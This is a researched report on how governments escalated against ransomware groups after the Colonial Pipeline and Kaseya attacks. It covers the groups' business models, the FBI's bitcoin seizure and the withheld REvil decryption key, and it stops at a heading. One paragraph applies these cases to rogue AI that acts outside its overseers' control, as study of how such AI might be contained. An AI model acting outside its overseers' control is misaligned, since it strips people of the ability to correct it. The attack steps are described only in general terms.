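# Government escalation after ransomware attacks on pipelines and hospitals

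## How ransomware groups work and what governments can do to them

Ransomware is malicious software that locks the files on a victim's computers so that an attacker can demand money to unlock them. The crime became a workable business in 2013, when a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency (NCA). Most attackers now also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. A ransomware group is the criminal organisation behind such attacks.

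The research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, The Record reported in *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, while the number of attacks that groups claimed rose by half. The victim, its insurer and the police handle nearly all of these attacks. But a few stop a fuel pipeline or a hospital, and governments may then use intelligence agencies, soldiers and diplomats against the group responsible. The cases of the past five years can help show whether that response limits what a criminal group can become.

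### One attack, from break-in to payment

A ransomware attack starts with access to a network. The hacker may scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, try common passwords, or buy a stolen login. Dealers called initial access brokers sell this access. The Record, citing figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ, reported that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

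Attackers rarely choose a victim beforehand. They find ways into many networks, then sort them by how much the owners could pay. The NCSC and NCA point out that supply chains are so complex that criminals cannot know whether an attack will disrupt health care or other critical services. A group can therefore cause a national emergency without meaning to.

Ransomware attacks are usually carried out by affiliates, hackers who use somebody else's tools. The operators are the core members who write the malware, run the servers and own the group's name. This arrangement is called "ransomware as a service". DarkSide, the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, worked this way, as did LockBit, at times the most active group in the world. According to an indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*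 (2024), LockBit's developer, Dmitry Khoroshev, gave affiliates an online control panel and took 20% of each ransom. Victims paid LockBit at least $500 million, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million.

Once inside, the affiliate spreads through the network, often using the same software as system administrators, copies out valuable data and deletes any backups within reach. The ransomware then encrypts the files so that only a private key held by the criminals can restore them. The criminals offer to sell the victim a decryptor, which is a program or key that unlocks the files.

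The attackers and the victim then bargain, usually in a private chat. Max Smeets, a researcher who studied data seized from LockBit, says its affiliates routinely named a price, unlocked two files free as proof and threatened to publish stolen data (Computer Weekly, *Streisand effect*). Most groups leave room to haggle with richer victims. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analysed 481 attacks and, separately, 237 negotiation transcripts. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay, and the number of messages exchanged was the best predictor of a discount.

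A victim with good backups can ignore the locked files, so ransomware groups added leak sites, where they name victims and publish the stolen data of those who refuse to pay. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, cites earlier research which found that victims were willing to pay ransoms 5.5 times as large when the attackers had also taken data.

Victims pay in bitcoin or another cryptocurrency. Operators and affiliates split the ransom, then convert it to ordinary money through exchanges, sometimes in many small transfers. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so splitting each ransom leaves a visible pattern. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti group, used that pattern to identify $83.9 million in likely ransoms that had gone unnoticed. It also found that a significant part of Conti's money went through low-risk exchanges, where authorities have a chance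 to monitor and seize it.

Conti was organised more like a firm. It paid most of its hackers a salary and commission, and the core group kept most of the profit. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) notes that under the more common service model, affiliates can move freely between groups in search of a better commission or better software. They take their skills with them and do not depend on any one group.

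Many operators forbid affiliates from attacking hospitals and critical infrastructure. The NCSC and NCA interpret these rules as an attempt to manage police attention, which would mean that the criminals themselves think notoriety is dangerous. Enforcement is uneven, though. Some operators vet a victim before supplying the software, while others only drop the offending affiliate afterwards. LockBit promised to ban the affiliates who hit a children's hospital in Toronto, but Smeets found that it never did.

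### Why a group's name is worth money

A ransomware victim who pays must trust the criminal to return the files. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models this as a repeated game. Suppose a victim values the files at *v*, faces a ransom *r*, and expects payment to recover the files with probability *β*. The victim pays only if *r* < *βv*. The criminal collects *r* but bears a small cost *c* in returning the files, mainly from guiding victims through decryption.

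If victims lump all ransomware together, no single criminal can change *β*, their belief that paying will get their files back. Returning files then costs the criminal *c* and earns nothing, so no criminal does it. *β* falls to zero and victims stop paying. If victims can tell groups apart, and a single broken promise ends all future payments, returning files becomes profitable for almost any criminal who plans to stay in business. In one worked example, where returning files costs 1% of what the most valuable files are worth, the criminal only needs to value the next period's income at about 2% of today's for this to hold.

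In the model, a criminal with a long good record can occasionally cheat a victim without lowering the average much. In practice, most paying victims now seem to get something for their money. Of those in the study by Meurs and colleagues, 2.5% never received a decryption key and another 6.7% got one that was partial, late or at first unusable. A promise to delete stolen data is worth much less, because the victim cannot check whether it was kept. Servers seized from LockBit allegedly still held the data of victims who had paid.

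So a ransomware group needs to be known. State hackers depend on stealth, but ransomware groups advertise their attacks to persuade the next victim that paying works. Smeets draws this contrast in a talk that SentinelOne published as *The Ransomware Trust Paradox*. Operators in trouble can hide by rebranding under a new group name, but the new name has no track record. Meurs and colleagues observe that operators therefore have a reason to let people know of their connection to the old group, which weakens the disguise.

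It also gives the authorities something to attack besides servers. When the NCA and its partners seized LockBit's systems in February 2024, they also publicised the group's lies. Eighty affiliates had earned ransoms under the previous version of LockBit; a relaunched version received eight payments between December 2024 and April 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Affiliates and payments are different measures, and the periods differ in length, so the figures don't give an exact rate of decline, but eight payments in about five months is very few for a group of LockBit's former size.

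### Safe havens

Most high-end ransomware criminals live in a safe haven, a country that neither prosecutes nor extradites them, most often Russia. *Releasing the Hounds?*, a paper on cyber operations against ransomware, describes them as resistant to traditional policing for that reason. British agencies judged in 2023 that the Russian state usually did no more than tolerate these groups.

That tolerance is conditional. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes a bargain in which Russian security services protect criminals who are useful to them and sacrifice those who are not. In September 2024 American and European authorities moved against Cryptex and UAPS, two services that laundered criminal money. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Yet Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against four senior figures of Conti and its sister group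 Trickbot whom Germany had placed on the European Union's most-wanted list. Some of the evidence that these men are protected is anecdotal and comes from leaked chats, but the difference in treatment is clear. Foreign pressure can lead to arrests inside Russia when the state has little use for the people targeted.

### What governments can do

Criminologists who study how to prevent particular crimes often assume that offenders weigh effort and risk against reward. Meurs and colleagues sort five measures by which of these they change. Arrests and sanctions mainly raise the risk, freezing cryptocurrency and releasing decryptors cut the reward, and taking down leak sites raises the effort. Indictments, rewards for information, covert hacking and diplomacy fit the same scheme.

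| Tool | What the authorities do | Effect on the criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Detain a member, at home or in a country that cooperates | Raises risk, above all for those who travel |
| Indictment | Charge a named person, sometimes years before an arrest | Raises risk by making foreign travel dangerous |
| Reward | Offer money for information about a member | Raises risk by giving associates a reason to inform |
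| Sanctions | Freeze assets and restrict travel and dealings with a named person | Raise risk; cut reward by making payment legally hazardous |
| Seizure of cryptocurrency | Freeze or take back ransom money | Cuts reward |
| Release of a decryptor | Let victims unlock their files free of charge | Cuts reward |
| Takedown | Seize or disable servers and websites | Raises effort, because the group must rebuild |
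| Covert hacking | Enter the group's systems to spy on or disrupt it | Raises effort; raises risk by exposing members |
| Diplomatic pressure | Press the host country to act | Raises risk by making the haven less safe |

Arrest is the surest of these measures and the hardest to carry out. It works on people within reach, such as the two American security professionals who were sentenced to four years each in 2026 for attacks with the ALPHV group's ransomware, according to solomonh's *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later*. When suspects are in a safe haven, governments fall back on measures that don't require help from local police. Police forces now do some of the hacking themselves, seizing or re-routing criminals' technology, according to *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive* from RUSI, a British defence institute. This has made takedowns harder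 to distinguish from covert operations.

Sanctions can be useful even when the target has no bank account to freeze. RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce* explains that Britain uses them to expose criminals' identities, make it harder to convert ransoms into money, and make other criminals wary of the person named. Governments can also sanction ransomware groups' suppliers. In July 2026 the United States sanctioned a private-network provider that sold to ransomware groups and a man who sold tools for disguising malware, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

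Governments usually combine several tools. Within three months of the LockBit takedown, American prosecutors had indicted Khoroshev on 26 counts, the State Department had offered up to $10 million for information leading to his capture, and three countries had sanctioned him. Investigators had also developed a way to decrypt some victims' files. But of the six alleged members charged by then, only two were in custody, and Khoroshev was not one of them.

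### The claim under test

People who expect notoriety to ruin a criminal group are relying on a chain of three links:

1. A very visible attack draws a concentrated government response.
2. That response stops the group or shrinks it.
3. The loss of the group limits its members and the trade as a whole.

Each case below goes through the chain link by link, because any link can hold while the next one fails.

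The first link assumes a visibility threshold, a level of public harm above which a government concentrates its powers on one group. Officials have talked as if there were one. In June 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said of ransomware attacks that "when they target critical infrastructure, we will spare no effort in our response". She added, in *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*, that prosecutors now reported ransomware incidents the same way they reported critical threats to national security. But a speech is weak evidence of what a government will do next time, and authorities may go after the groups with the most victims, whether or not any single attack made the news.

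The second link is hard to show because groups also close for reasons of their own, so one that vanishes a few weeks after a police raid may have been about to close anyway. Some end in an exit scam, in which the operators shut down and keep the money they owe their affiliates. At Conti, the man in charge appears to have left in early 2022 with most of the wage money. The NCSC and NCA report that a wallet linked to him held about $95 million at the time, while the people he left behind had to disband temporarily for lack of funds.

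The third link requires distinguishing what happens to a group, to its members and to the ransomware trade as a whole. A group is a name, some servers and a set of working relationships, all of which can disappear while its members remain free and keep their skills and savings. They may then join a rival or start again. Even if many of them retire, the trade can grow if others replace them. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, also separate effects on one actor from effects on the whole ecosystem, and they warn against mistaking publicity for impact. In 2025, after police had broken up several major groups, smaller independent groups kept operating and the number of claimed attacks reached a record.

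Government responses to ransomware matter to people who study rogue AI, meaning AI that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and outside their control. Some of them expect rogue AI to draw a similar response if it causes visible harm. In the fictional *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments and AI companies go after the most harmful rogue AIs first and shut many of them down. The history of ransomware groups shows how governments have treated real outlaws who operate through computers, hide across borders and need money to grow.

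## Colonial Pipeline, 2021: the seized ransom and DarkSide's retreat

In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to close its main fuel line for most of a week. The 5,500-mile line carries 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States, according to a State Department notice in DataBreaches' *Reward Offers for Information to Bring DarkSide Ransomware Variant Co-Conspirators to Justice* (2021). Six days after the attack the president threatened the group responsible, DarkSide, and the group promptly announced that it was closing. Some evidence suggests that DarkSide's operators arranged their own exit and kept the money, although the timing makes the closure look like a response to the threat.

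### The attack and the shutdown

FBI investigators dated the break-in to 29 April, when hackers entered Colonial's network through a remote-access account, Courthouse News reported. The hackers stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data on 6 May. Shortly before five the next morning, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer, according to ISACA's *Did the FBI Hack Bitcoin*.

Colonial said the attackers had reached only its business network, not the systems that run the pipeline, and that it stopped the fuel as a precaution. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) relayed another explanation from several publications, that the attack had hit the billing system and left Colonial with no way to get paid. On either account, the emergency followed from Colonial's own decision, which the hackers may not have foreseen. DarkSide forbade its affiliates to attack health care, funeral services, schools, public bodies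 and non-profits, but had no such rule for pipelines.

Colonial reported the attack to the FBI the same day. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, agreed that night to pay $4.4 million, hoping to recover the encrypted data quickly, according to Nakashima's *US government denies disrupting Russian ransomware ring that hacked Colonial Pipeline* (2021). About 75 bitcoin reached the hackers on 8 May. Fuel deliveries resumed only on 12 May, according to Security Systems News' *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency paid by Colonial Pipeline to hackers*. In the meantime, drivers in the southeast emptied filling stations.

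The federal government's public response in those days dealt mostly with fuel supply. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists the measures in force by 11 May. Regulators suspended a fuel standard in three states and the District of Columbia, and let tanker drivers serving 18 states and the District work longer hours. Officials asked railways how much fuel they could carry and surveyed the available ships. The Defense Department and the FBI both belonged to the group coordinating the response, but only one item on the list concerns the attackers, an alert in which the FBI identified DarkSide's software and told other companies how to detect it.

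Action against the hackers' equipment had begun earlier, on 8 May, when a few private companies, including firms that ran servers in the United States, cut off machines the hackers were using. The White House, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, took part, according to *Cyber sleuths blunted the pipeline hack* (Robertson and Turton, 2021). The hackers had been storing stolen data on these servers before sending it on to Russia. Colonial's files had not yet left, so investigators recovered them. The operation also disrupted attacks on more than two dozen other victims. It was possible within a day of the ransom note because the machines were in the United States and their owners cooperated.

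DarkSide had been collecting ransoms for months without provoking a comparable public response from the government. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 47 victims who had paid DarkSide a total of about $90 million. One of them, the chemical distributor Brenntag, paid $4.4 million on 11 May, almost exactly what Colonial had paid three days before. Yet the president's speeches were about the pipeline, and the FBI announced recovering only Colonial's ransom. Because the two ransoms were nearly equal, the comparison is good evidence that public harm drew the response. It is imperfect evidence because Colonial also called the FBI at once, which helped its case.

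### DarkSide closes

In a statement on 10 May, DarkSide came close to apologising. "Our goal is to make money and not creating problems for society," it wrote, and it promised to check each company that its affiliates wanted to encrypt. The operators were trying to reduce the public harm they caused while staying in business. The same day, President Biden said there was evidence that the hackers or their software were in Russia, and that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this".

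Biden went further on 13 May. He said that the Russian government had not been involved but that the criminals were probably living in Russia. He also said that his administration was in direct contact with Moscow and that the United States would "pursue a measure to disrupt their ability to operate". DarkSide's websites went offline that day.

The group's operator, who used the name Darksupp, then told affiliates that DarkSide had lost its leak site, its payment server and the servers that delivered stolen data. The Record's *Darkside ransomware gang says it lost control of its servers & money* (2021) quoted the message. The hosting company said only that it had acted "at the request of law enforcement agencies". Someone had also moved the group's money, including the affiliates' share, to an unknown address. DarkSide closed its affiliate programme, citing the loss of its servers and pressure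 from the United States. It said it would release decryptors for victims who had not yet paid, and pay its affiliates by 23 May.

Other criminals reacted within about a day. Ransomware operators find many of their affiliates on Russian-language forums, and the administrator of XSS, one of the most popular, banned discussion of ransomware programmes. In a post quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, the administrator wrote that there was "too much publicity" and that the word ransomware had become "dangerous and toxic". Two rival groups, REvil and Avaddon, said they would no longer allow attacks on hospitals, schools or governments. REvil also planned to stop advertising and work only with hackers it trusted. ITPro's *Ransomware operators in turmoil after Colonial Pipeline backlash* reported that another group, Babuk, handed its ransomware code to a different team. Customers of BitMix, which DarkSide used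 to disguise the source of its bitcoin, reported that they could no longer reach the service.

This is some of the best evidence that notoriety worries criminals, because they gave up things of value. XSS turned away business, and groups that stop advertising have fewer affiliates to choose from. But the security company Intel 471 warned that the operators were avoiding attention, not repenting, and expected many of them to return under new names. REvil abandoned its caution in July, when it carried out the Kaseya attack, which hit far more organisations at once than DarkSide ever had.

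### Who took the servers?

DarkSide vanished almost immediately after Biden promised disruption, so some people speculated that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, had knocked it offline. Four American officials told Nakashima that neither Cyber Command nor any other US agency was responsible. Michael Daniel, who had coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, also thought it unlikely. He said planners would first have to locate the servers, find out who owned them and which country they were in, and then get the operation approved. Six days was too short for that unless the government had prepared the operation before the Colonial attack.

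Daniel's argument is weaker than it sounds, because American agencies and companies had cut off servers in the United States within a day. It is more convincing for servers abroad. The officials' denial also does not rule out action by another country's police or by a hosting company that wanted to drop a notorious customer.

Elliptic found that a DarkSide wallet holding $5 million was emptied on 13 May. Zero Day's *Darkside Retreats to the Dark* pointed out that this alone did not show whether the FBI had taken the money or DarkSide had moved it. Dmitry Smilyanets, a Recorded Future analyst who followed the group on criminal forums, did not believe the operators were incompetent enough to lose control of the wallet. By 20 May he had seen at least four affiliates complain that DarkSide owed them amounts from $150,000 to more than $1 million.

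On 21 October, about $7 million in bitcoin belonging to DarkSide began to move for the first time since the group shut down five months earlier, according to Elliptic's *DarkSide bitcoins on the move following government cyberattack against REvil ransomware group* (2021). The company linked the transfer to news that an American-led operation had hacked REvil, which would have given anyone holding DarkSide's money a reason to hide it better. If Elliptic was right about who held the coins, DarkSide's operators still had millions of dollars after telling their affiliates that the money was gone.

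So DarkSide's claim about the money was probably false, or at least badly exaggerated. Its claim about the servers may still have been true, and a real seizure would have given the group an excellent excuse for not paying its affiliates.

In either version, visibility played some role. Within a week of becoming famous, the operators abandoned a name that had brought in $90 million in less than a year. But if this was an exit scam, the attention gave them a reason to leave and a cover story, and their own affiliates lost the most.

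### How the FBI recovered most of the ransom

On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin Colonial had paid. An FBI agent's affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), explains how the bureau found the bitcoin and refers to Colonial as "Victim X".

Colonial's early report made the search much easier. On 8 May, the day it paid, the company told the FBI which bitcoin address the hackers had given it. An address works much like an account number. The agent could follow the coins from it using an ordinary website that displays bitcoin's public ledger.

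| Date | Movement of the ransom |
|---|---|
| 8 May | Two payments, 75.0005 bitcoin in total, arrive at the hackers' address |
| 8 May | The coins pass through two more addresses and then divide, with 11.25 going one way and 63.75 the other |
| 9 May | Of the larger part, 63.7 move on to a new address |
| 27 May | Those 63.7, along with 5.9 from other addresses in the same wallet, go to a single address |
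| 7 June | A judge signs a seizure warrant, and the address empties |

To seize the coins after finding them, the FBI needed the bitcoin address's private key, a kind of password, because only someone with the key can send the coins elsewhere. No bank can freeze a bitcoin address on a court's orders. The affidavit states in one sentence that the FBI had the key in Northern California.

The FBI has never explained how it got the key. In the public copy of the affidavit, the sentence about the 27 May transfer has a gap at the start, and the agent does not say who moved the coins. The FBI may have moved them to an address of its own, or the hackers may have sent them to an address whose key it already had. Motherboard's *How Did the Feds Seize the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Bitcoins* raised a third possibility based on the wording of the warrant, that the bureau had served a warrant on a company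 in California. The Stack reported that Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, denied any part in the seizure. Elvis Chan, an FBI official in San Francisco, declined to give details in case the bureau wanted to use the technique again. "I don't want to give up our tradecraft," he said, according to Protos' *FBI didn't hack Bitcoin* (2021).

The secrecy makes it hard to know how much other criminals had to fear. Every affiliate's savings were at risk if the FBI had a method that worked on most wallets, but if one hacker had simply been careless with a key, others could easily avoid the same mistake. Chan's answer hints at a broader method, though an investigator might say the same thing in either case.

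Officials said that they had recovered the majority of the ransom. That was true of the coins, but less so of the dollars. The FBI got back 63.7 of 75 bitcoin, or 85%. When Colonial paid, its 75 bitcoin were worth about $4.3 million, which is roughly $57,300 each. By 7 June the 63.7 were worth $2.3 million, or about $36,100 each. Bitcoin had lost 37% of its value in a month, so the seizure covered 85% of the coins but only 53% of the dollars:

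0.85 × (36,100 ÷ 57,300) ≈ 0.53

At the price on the day of the payment, the same coins would have been worth about $3.65 million.

The ledger also suggests that the seized money was the share of the affiliate who carried out the attack. Elliptic's co-founder argued this in *US Authorities Seize the Affiliate's Share of the DarkSide Ransom* (Robinson, 2021), and Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to the same view. The figures in the affidavit support it. The ransom was split on 8 May into parts of 15.0% and 85.0%, and ransomware operators normally take the smaller part as commission. The 63.7 bitcoin that the FBI seized came from the larger part. This doesn't prove who controlled each address, but there is no other obvious reason to split a ransom so exactly within hours of its arrival.

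DarkSide's operators kept their 11.25 bitcoin of Colonial's ransom. The $2.3 million seized was only about 2.5% of the $90 million that the group had taken from its victims. The affiliate who broke into Colonial fared much worse, having caused a national emergency and lost nearly everything they had earned from the attack.

The FBI's seizure shows that the authorities could reach DarkSide money, but it doesn't confirm that they had reached the operators' money by the time DarkSide announced its losses, on or about 14 May. The coins that the FBI seized did not move until 27 May. They were also in the affiliate's wallet, while the loss that DarkSide reported was from its own payment server. The dates weaken KrebsOnSecurity's view that the seizure supported DarkSide's story of an involuntary closure.

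### New priorities in Washington

The Justice Department credited the seizure to its Ransomware and Digital Extortion Task Force, and Monaco called it the team's first operation of this kind. The department had set up the task force in April, before the Colonial attack. On 3 June, Monaco told federal prosecutors to report their ransomware cases centrally, a step that a group led by technology companies had already recommended in an 81-page report. The attack seems to have given urgency and political backing to plans that officials and companies already had.

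American officials had already begun to treat ransomware as a serious threat because attacks were increasing. Within days, the Colonial Pipeline attack drew in the president, the intelligence agencies and diplomats, and focused their attention on DarkSide. This suggests that the visibility threshold marks an escalation in the government's response more than its start.

Diplomacy took longer to produce results. Biden was due to meet Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June, and his press secretary said the message would be that "responsible states do not harbor ransomware criminals" (Fortune, 2021). The two governments set up a group of experts on ransomware that month. American officials used it to give Russia information about people there who had attacked critical infrastructure in the United States.

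In early November, Monaco told the Associated Press that "we have not seen a material change in the landscape" since Biden's warnings to Putin, according to WHDH's *US charges 2 suspected major ransomware operators*. On 4 November, six months after the attack, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on DarkSide's leaders and up to $5 million for information on affiliates, as reported in The Verge's *US government offers $10 million bounty for information on Colonial Pipeline hackers* (2021).

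### What became of DarkSide's people

By then some of DarkSide's operators had probably worked under another name, BlackMatter, and shut down again. BlackMatter began recruiting affiliates in July 2021, two months after DarkSide closed. In October the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA described it as a possible rebrand of DarkSide. BlackMatter's published rules put oil and gas pipelines off limits, so if these were the same operators, they had learned from Colonial. But in September BlackMatter attacked an Iowa farm cooperative that handles grain and animal feed, and demanded $5.9 million.

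BlackMatter lasted about four months. At the start of November it told affiliates that it was closing because of pressure from the authorities and that part of its team was no longer available. As with DarkSide, the only evidence for this was the group's own word. The people behind the two groups had abandoned two brand names in six months under heavy pressure, but they stayed in business. The FBI later linked many of the developers and money launderers of ALPHV, the group behind the 2024 Change Healthcare attack, to DarkSide and BlackMatter.

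On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had arrested 14 alleged members of REvil at the request of the United States. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official said, without giving a name, that one of them was "responsible for the attack against Colonial Pipeline last spring". If the official was right, eight months of diplomacy had led to the arrest of a Colonial Pipeline attacker in a safe haven for ransomware groups.

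Russia's motives for the arrests were unclear. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that Russia had placed 100,000 troops along the Ukrainian border, and that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to ease the tension. The White House official said the United States considered the arrests unrelated to Ukraine, but would not speak about the Kremlin's motives. Both explanations could be partly true, since the United States had supplied the names and Russia chose to act on them when doing so might be useful.

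The arrests also added to confusion about who had attacked Colonial. Some news reports, such as *DOJ charges two men in REvil ransomware attacks*, blame REvil, but the FBI attributed the attack to DarkSide, a separate group. The mistake is easy to make because security companies had long suspected that the two groups shared some leaders, and a REvil representative had helped spread DarkSide's farewell message. The arrest of a Colonial suspect among alleged REvil members probably reflects how loosely such groups are organised, as Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022) suggested.

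Russian prosecutors brought eight of the 14 to trial, according to Security Affairs. A court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them in October 2024 to between four and a half and six years. The other four received five years each in June 2025 but were released because they had already spent long enough in custody. Their convictions were for fraud with stolen payment cards, and the case did not concern REvil's well-known ransomware attacks, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). The United States had not pursued the matter after the arrests, for reasons that remain unclear, according to DataBreaches' *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024).

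It is unclear whether the Colonial suspect was among the eight. As of late 2026, American prosecutors do not appear to have publicly charged anyone over the attack. The firmest penalty on record is still the seizure, in the first month, of 63.7 bitcoin from an affiliate the FBI has never publicly named.

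## Kaseya, 2021: how REvil was broken up

After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the ransomware group REvil said it would no longer allow attacks on hospitals, schools or governments. Within two months its hackers had forced American beef plants to stop work and locked computers at up to 1,500 businesses and institutions, including schools and hospitals. American agencies and at least one ally broke into the group's servers, and REvil closed that October. An American court later sentenced one REvil hacker to more than 13 years in prison. The man German police call the group's leader probably still lives in Russia.

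### From a meat packer to 1,500 businesses

REvil was probably a rebrand of GandCrab, an earlier group that closed in May 2019, boasting that it had extorted more than $2 billion. REvil appeared at about the same time. Its public representative, who called himself UNKN or Unknown, deposited $1 million with a Russian crime forum to show that he was serious, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The group preferred to target companies with annual revenues above $100 million and insurance that would pay a ransom. IBM researchers estimated that it earned more than $120 million in 2020, Krebs on Security reported.

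Around the start of June 2021, REvil attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor. The attack shut American beef plants, and meat prices rose around the world. JBS paid $11 million in bitcoin, according to *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* (2022). The FBI publicly blamed REvil on 2 June, and the White House said it was raising the matter with Moscow.

The next attack, on 2 July, spread through VSA, a program that the Florida company Kaseya sells for managing computers remotely. Many of Kaseya's customers are managed service providers, firms that look after the computers of smaller businesses and use VSA to install software on all their clients' machines from one place. The hackers exploited a flaw in VSA that had no fix yet, and made the program deliver ransomware as if it were an update.

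Kaseya said the ransomware directly infected 54 of its clients and reached between 800 and 1,500 businesses in all, according to Packet Storm's *FBI reportedly withheld ransomware key from business for 3 weeks*. A Swedish supermarket chain was among the businesses affected. REvil asked for $70 million, more than six times what JBS had paid, and Kaseya refused.

REvil had been extorting companies for two years by then. In *Ransomware Enforcement Operations in 2020 and 2021*, Vögele (2022) counted 288 REvil attacks in those two years but found no operation against the group before mid-2021. After the JBS and Kaseya attacks, authorities acted against it at least five times. This fits the idea of a visibility threshold, although Vögele counted only operations that became public and would have missed a quiet investigation.

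Tom Kellermann, a software executive who advised the US Secret Service, credited a change of policy. He said that after Monaco decided to treat attacks on critical infrastructure as a national security matter, the Justice Department could ask the intelligence agencies and the military for help. "Since then, the gloves have come off," he told Reuters, in a report published by Arab News as *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021).

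### Inside REvil's servers

Most of what the public knows about the counterattack comes from anonymous officials who spoke to the Washington Post and Reuters, though some of it has firmer support.

| Date in 2021 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during July | A US ally hacks REvil's servers | Unnamed officials |
| 2 July | Ransomware spreads through Kaseya's software | Kaseya and its customers; a hacker later pleaded guilty |
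| 13 July | REvil's websites go offline | Anyone could see it |
| 21 July | The FBI releases a key that unlocks the victims' files | Unnamed officials at first; FBI leaders later defended the timing |
| 11 September | REvil's leak site names victims again | Anyone could see it |
| September or October | US Cyber Command diverts visitors from REvil's site | Unnamed officials |
| 17 October | REvil's new leader says the server is compromised and leaves | The leader's own forum posts |

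Nobody has publicly identified the ally. Accounts also differ on when the hack took place. Krebs on Security places the FBI inside the servers before the Kaseya attack, while Packet Storm dates the FBI's access to some time after the JBS attack. Alperovitch and Ward (2021) write in *REvil Is Down—For Now*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that the ally's operation began "earlier this year", but they also describe it as a July hack. The timing matters because if investigators were already watching REvil on 2 July, they may have had some chance to see the Kaseya attack coming. Krebs on Security adds only that the FBI could not reveal what it was doing at the time.

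The FBI used this access to obtain a decryption key that worked for all of the Kaseya victims. It withheld the key for almost three weeks while hundreds of organisations struggled to restore their systems.

### The withheld key

The FBI was planning an operation against REvil and did not want to alert the group, according to the Washington Post report summarised in Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*. If victims had recovered their files without paying, the hackers would have realised that somebody had got into their servers. Other agencies agreed to wait, partly because a government assessment had found the damage less severe than officials first feared.

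The planned operation never took place. REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, before the FBI could act. CPO Magazine pointed out that this left some victims worse off, because they could no longer pay the criminals. The FBI held the key for another eight days. Analysts cited by the Post estimated that releasing the key earlier could have saved victims millions of dollars in recovery costs.

The leading Democrat and Republican on the House oversight committee jointly demanded an explanation (Office of Rep. James Comer, *Comer seeks answers on FBI's handling of widespread ransomware attack*, 2021). Comer, the Republican, complained at a hearing in November that officials did not consider what such decisions cost businesses. Bryan Vorndran, head of the FBI's cyber division, could not say whether anyone had calculated that cost. SC Media reported that another member of Congress told FBI director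 Christopher Wray that helping victims had to come before disrupting criminals.

Vorndran compared the choice to treating a relative's disease. He said most people would accept some discomfort for the patient if a slower treatment could eradicate the illness. According to MeriTalk, Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, told the committee that the right time to act was "something between zero and infinity". He said acting at once might let the criminals escape with their access to other victims, while waiting too long would produce too many victims.

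The FBI also defended the delay by saying it had to test the decryption software for hidden backdoors before letting American companies run it, because criminals in Russia had written it, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the security firm Emsisoft, which already knew REvil's software well, needed only about ten minutes to build its own tool once it had the key. It said an unfamiliar type would have taken a few hours. The risk of backdoors was a good reason not to hand out the criminals' program, but it doesn't explain a delay of nearly three weeks.

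The case for secrecy was strongest in the first eleven days, when REvil was still online and bargaining with victims, and much weaker after 13 July. Later events also suggest that the FBI overestimated how alert the hackers were. According to Alperovitch and Ward, REvil apparently missed the significance of both the FBI's release of the key in July and the Post's September report on how the bureau had obtained it, and kept using the compromised servers until mid-October. The FBI could not have counted on such carelessness in July, but its secrecy harmed the victims and seems to have gained very little.

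### Why REvil vanished in July

Four days before REvil disappeared, Biden pressed Putin in a phone call to act against ransomware groups. Many observers therefore suspected that Moscow had ordered REvil to stop or that American hackers had attacked it. Neither theory has much support, and by November MeriTalk was describing the disappearance as a tactical move by the group itself.

REvil's members blamed UNKN for the shutdown of their sites. They said he went silent without warning shortly after the Kaseya attack, and that they took the sites down while they tried to find out whether the police had caught him, eventually assuming he had died. The Record's *REvil gang shuts down for the second time after its Tor* (2021) reports instead that UNKN shut down the servers himself and left with the group's money, so REvil could not pay many of its affiliates.

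The evidence now favours The Record's account, at least about his death. In 2026 Germany's federal police identified UNKN as Daniil Shchukin, a 31-year-old from Krasnodar in southern Russia. Krebs on Security ran the police photographs through a face-matching website and found pictures of a 2023 birthday party in Krasnodar, where a young man called Daniel wore the same watch. Krebs on Security also cautions that little connects Shchukin to UNKN's forum accounts. If the German police are right, REvil's leader left the group within days of its most famous attack and apparently took the affiliates' money, as DarkSide's operators seem to have done in May 2021.

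The attention may have frightened him, or he may have seen a convenient moment to steal. Nothing he has said in public settles it.

### The return and the October operation

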